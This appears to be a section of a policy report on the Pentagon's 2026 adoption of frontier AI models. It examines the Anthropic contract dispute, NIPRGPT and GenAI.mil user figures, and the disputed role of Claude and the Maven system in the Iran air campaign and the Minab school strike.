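Eight companies now have agreements for the classified networks where Claude had been the only frontier model known to be in use, though much of this expansion was coming anyway. The Pentagon had planned to put four model makers on GenAI.mil before its talks with Anthropic collapsed, so the dispute removed one of them and probably sped up the addition of the rest. Several of the eight companies with May agreements mainly provide chips or cloud services. Reflection is the clearest newcomer whose main business is building models.

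Most of the evidence that the dispute narrowed the field concerns companies' fears. Trade associations told Lin that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and worried that the government could do the same to them without warning. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with concerns. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defense-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent. These parties had reasons to stress the damage, but they were describing a penalty far larger than the loss of one contract.

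Contractors may also avoid Claude more widely than the law requires. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's summary, the Justice Department said the designation in the California case would not stop contractors from using Claude in work for other customers or as a general tool for writing software. But after the appeals ruling on the other designation, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports.

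The appeals ruling could also affect companies unrelated to AI. Many software licenses restrict what a customer may do, and CCIA, which represents technology companies and backed Anthropic in court, warns that the Pentagon could now treat such terms as a security risk. Anthropic goes further in its petition for rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). That somewhat overstates his power, because he must still find in writing that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But Lin found that Hegseth had used boilerplate to meet a similar requirement in the other law.

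No other frontier company has publicly refused the Pentagon's terms since February. That is only weak evidence that the terms deterred no one, because a firm that quietly decides not to bid leaves no record. A company's size probably matters too. In April, news reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model while the company was still fighting its designation. A small supplier with an ordinary model could not expect the same treatment, or afford two lawsuits.

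The Pentagon now has more suppliers, but their terms are probably more alike. A company that wants to set its own limits has seen that doing so can hurt it. The division could choose among several models for its summarizer, but if the commander wanted to rule out certain uses, the Army would have to write the rules itself.

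## What military use of frontier models has shown so far

About half a million military staff now use frontier models regularly for office work, and Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used one in its 2026 air campaign against Iran. Neither use shows whether delay harms the military more than error does. Officials have counted the office users but have not published any measurement of what those users gained. On the first day of the air campaign, US missiles hit a school. Pentagon investigators reportedly blame old intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI software, in a review the Pentagon had not released by late September.

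### The Air Force's experiment

In June 2024 the Air Force released NIPRGPT, a chatbot named after NIPRNet, the military's main unclassified network. Units paid nothing for it, and the Air Force Research Laboratory, which ran the project, suggested using it for correspondence, background papers and code. Albon (2024) reported in *Air Force’s ChatGPT-like AI pilot draws 80K users in initial months* that about 80,000 people tried it in the first three months. Officials did not expect to keep it. After five months one of them told DefenseScoop that it was "at its heart, a research experiment".

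The Army blocked NIPRGPT, the Air Force's AI chatbot, from its networks in April 2025 over concerns about cybersecurity and data governance, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. Some AI companies also complained that the Air Force was spending time and money on a kind of product they already sold.

The Air Force had planned to close its NIPRGPT chatbot during 2026, but after GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025, the Air Force moved the closure up to December 31. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reports that more than 700,000 people across the department had used NIPRGPT by then. They got three weeks' notice and no export tool. Their chat histories would disappear, so they had to copy out or recreate any important work that existed only in the chatbot.

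No mission is publicly known to have depended on NIPRGPT, so ending it caused little disruption. But the Air Force gave users no easy way to leave a product it controlled, which suggests that leaving a supplier's product could also be difficult. The Air Force says the experiment shaped the requirements and guardrails for GenAI.mil, although GAO found no systematic record of such lessons.

### Counting GenAI.mil's users

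A pop-up on government computers introduced GenAI.mil with the words "I want YOU to use AI." A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in the office wondered whether they had been hacked. Even so, DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reported that nearly every service had made the portal its preferred AI platform within two months.

| Date in 2026 | Figure | Who gave it |
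|---|---|---|
| February 9 | More than 1 million unique users | The Pentagon, in a press release |
| May 22 | 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts | Emil Michael's office, in a LinkedIn post reported that day |
| June 12 | 1.5 million people "using AI every day" | Michael |
| July 2 | Almost 1.7 million users | The Pentagon |
| September 22 | 1.7 million people who have used it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day | James Mazol, Michael's deputy |
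| September 24 | More than 2 million users in one week | A senior Pentagon official, as reported that day |

These figures count different things. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* counted a million "unique users", which would include anyone who logged in only once. Michael's claim of 1.5 million daily users, which DefenseScoop (2026) reported, looks wrong. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) gave a total of 57 million prompts, which is 44 per user, or about 350,000 a day since the opening. For 1.5 million people to send even one prompt a day in June, use would have had to be more than four times that daily average. Mazol's figure of half a million, which Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, is much more plausible.

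The September figures also conflict, because a portal cannot have more users in one week than it has ever had. Graham (2026) reported the larger, weekly figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Mazol may have been repeating the July total, which Kelley (2026) gave in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. ChatGPT and Grok joined the portal at the end of August and may have brought in new users. The two officials may also have counted different things.

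The starting figure is even less reliable. Michael said the department had 80,000 AI users in December 2025. Mazol gave the same number for the start of Trump's second term, almost a year earlier, and it matches what the Air Force reported for NIPRGPT alone in September 2024. By December 2025, more than 700,000 people had tried NIPRGPT. If the 80,000 were regular users, they should be compared with Mazol's half a million, which makes the increase sixfold rather than twentyfold.

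A sixfold increase is still impressive. One in six of the department's three million people took up a new tool within ten months. Michael's explanation, that before GenAI.mil staff did not know where to go or what the rules allowed, is plausible. This is good evidence that removing barriers gets people to use AI, but it does not show whether they work better with it.

### What the users gained

The Department of War says GenAI.mil is "cutting many tasks from months to days". It does not say which tasks, who timed them or whether the results were as good. One known use is writing reports to Congress (Hale 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Congressional staff now have to check the figures in those reports, which may offset some of the time saved.

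Users' accounts are mixed. One official told Vincent in September that they use the portal for anything they can, and that staff may not bring them a product they haven't run through AI at least once. The official wants to force people to learn, which is reasonable, but the rule makes the user counts weaker evidence, since someone can paste a finished memo into the chatbot just to comply.

The most specific productivity figure available is still one official's estimate that unspecified work took 20 minutes with Claude at home and four hours on government systems. The official blamed the lack of connections and agents, neither of which a newer model in the same chat window would have supplied. For this user, Hegseth's 30-day target therefore addressed the wrong delay.

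Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that the spread of AI into every product "scares me", mainly because computing power is scarce. He wants models of the right size for each job, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of giving everyone the newest one.

If each of GenAI.mil's half a million regular users saved one hour a week, the total would equal the work of about 12,500 full-time staff, and delaying the portal by a year would have lost a great deal of staff time. But nobody has shown that users save that hour. The Pentagon opened the portal to everyone on the same day, so it has no group of similar staff without the tool to compare users with.

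The Pentagon will soon have another chance to measure how frontier models affect intelligence work. Mazol said the models would spread to the Secret and Top Secret networks. The Pentagon could give half of the Army's divisions access three months before the rest, then compare how long the two groups' intelligence staffs take to prepare a morning summary and how many important reports they miss. That would delay some units, but computing shortages may force a staggered start anyway.

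### Claude in Operation Epic Fury

The air campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on February 28, 2026. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry report 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Reports consistently say that Central Command used Claude inside the Maven Smart System, but they differ on what it did there. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that listed intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. The Decoder summarized a Washington Post report that "the system" suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritize the first day's targets.

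Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a smaller role. Maven finds possible targets, matches weapons to them and assesses the damage, and much of its software is older than any chatbot. Drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi, the article calls Claude an add-on that coordinated Maven's other parts and made them easier to operate, but did not recommend targets directly. A source likewise told CBS News that Claude mainly sifted and summarized intelligence reports. Many of the claims of a larger role probably describe Maven as a whole. But HSToday's *Algorithmic Warfare in the Iran Conflict* notes that Claude's precise function remains classified, so outsiders cannot rule out that it suggested some targets.

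People were supposed to check the targets at several points. In Defense One's account, intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places troops may not strike, such as schools. Specialists choose the weapons, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, and other staff turn the list into a plan and then into orders. Pentagon policy requires a human to select every target. The public does not know how long anyone spent on each one. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, although many people work at once and planners would have prepared much of the list in advance.

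Speed is the only benefit with public numbers, and those are hard to interpret. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the first day of operations against Iran as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Yet Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said the operations were nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If US forces managed about half as much in 2003 without Maven, the limit before Maven cannot have been a tenth. The tenfold figure may instead refer to how fast a given number of staff can prepare targets, which would be a real but different gain.

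There is no public count of how many of the 13,000 strikes hit what planners thought they were hitting. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how Maven had performed. Even if only one strike in 1,000 had hit the wrong place, that would be 13, and the public might have heard of only the worst.

### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Reported deaths range from about 150 to 175, including some 120 children. A July letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) said this would be the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991 if the reports were true.

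The school building had once been part of a neighboring military base. By 2016 it had its own fence, public entrances, and a sports field on the asphalt, according to Just Security. The Defense Intelligence Agency's records still listed it as part of the base, and Central Command officers reportedly drew up the strike coordinates from those records without checking them against current images. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that sources told CNN officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

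No public evidence indicates that Claude chose the Iranian school as a target. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot had apparently not played a decisive part in the strike. In March, the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people.

In September a Bloomberg investigation, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, gave AI a larger but indirect share of the blame. Erfan (2026) summarizes it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a headline that goes well beyond the findings. The officials described three causes that compounded one another:

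- **Old data.** An analyst had noticed the changes to the site in 2019, but logged them in a system with no connection to the main database.
- **Staff cuts.** Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site.
- **Reliance on Maven.** Staff used it to do in minutes the vetting that once took hours, and some expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. It did not.

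Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Semafor's and Bloomberg's sources can both be right, because AI can contribute to an error without any model giving a wrong answer. Faster software produces more targets to check, and the Pentagon had cut the staff who checked them. The Intercept (2026) reported that the department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff to nine in 2025. Because the review is unpublished, outsiders can't tell how much each cause mattered, or whether ten specialists would have caught the mistake at that pace.

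The most useful detail for a buyer is that some staff believed Maven did a check that it did not do. Testers could have found this out beforehand by planting a few outdated records among real ones and seeing whether the software flagged them. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. If Palantir could add it within months of the strike, the Pentagon could probably have asked for it before the war. Advocates of adopting first could still fairly call this learning from use, and could fairly add that software for connecting databases is the obvious remedy for a warning stuck in the wrong one.

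The Pentagon has been slow to draw public lessons from the strike. By March 11, a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible for it, The Intercept reported. Independent investigators gave Central Command their findings in April, according to KEYT. In mid-July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that commanders had still not ordered the usual review of the intelligence. Central Command has declined to say whether AI had a role, citing the investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

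### Is quick adoption safer where mistakes are cheap?

The two settings broadly support matching the strictness of checks to the harm a mistake could do. When the Air Force closed NIPRGPT, people lost files and some time. When the Army distrusted it, it could block the tool without stopping anyone else from using it. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the school in Minab had been hit, but the military could not undo the strike.

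The harm from delay would also have varied by target. The intended target in Minab was apparently a naval base, which would still have been there the next day, although attacking in the first hours has the advantage of surprise. A mobile missile launcher may be gone in an hour. Taking another look at a recent satellite image of a fixed site would not have sacrificed much, so a single rule about speed makes little sense even within one air campaign.

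Nobody counts office mistakes, however, which weakens the comparison. The lack of reported harm from GenAI.mil may mean that its errors are minor, or that no one has traced a wrong figure in a memo back to the model.

Mistakes in office work can also carry over into targeting. The error in Minab began as a database entry that nobody corrected. It did no known harm for about a decade, until planners used it to choose a target. An error in an AI-written summary saved to a shared drive could do the same. If the division's summarizer confuses two buildings, the commander can easily check the original reports that morning. Six months later, a planner who finds the summary in a target file may not know that a model wrote it or which reports it came from. The Army could reduce this risk by having the summarizer attach sources and their dates to every line, and by requiring anyone who chooses targets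 to check the original reports. This will matter more once the chatbots that staff use for memos are also running on the Secret network, where planners work on targets.
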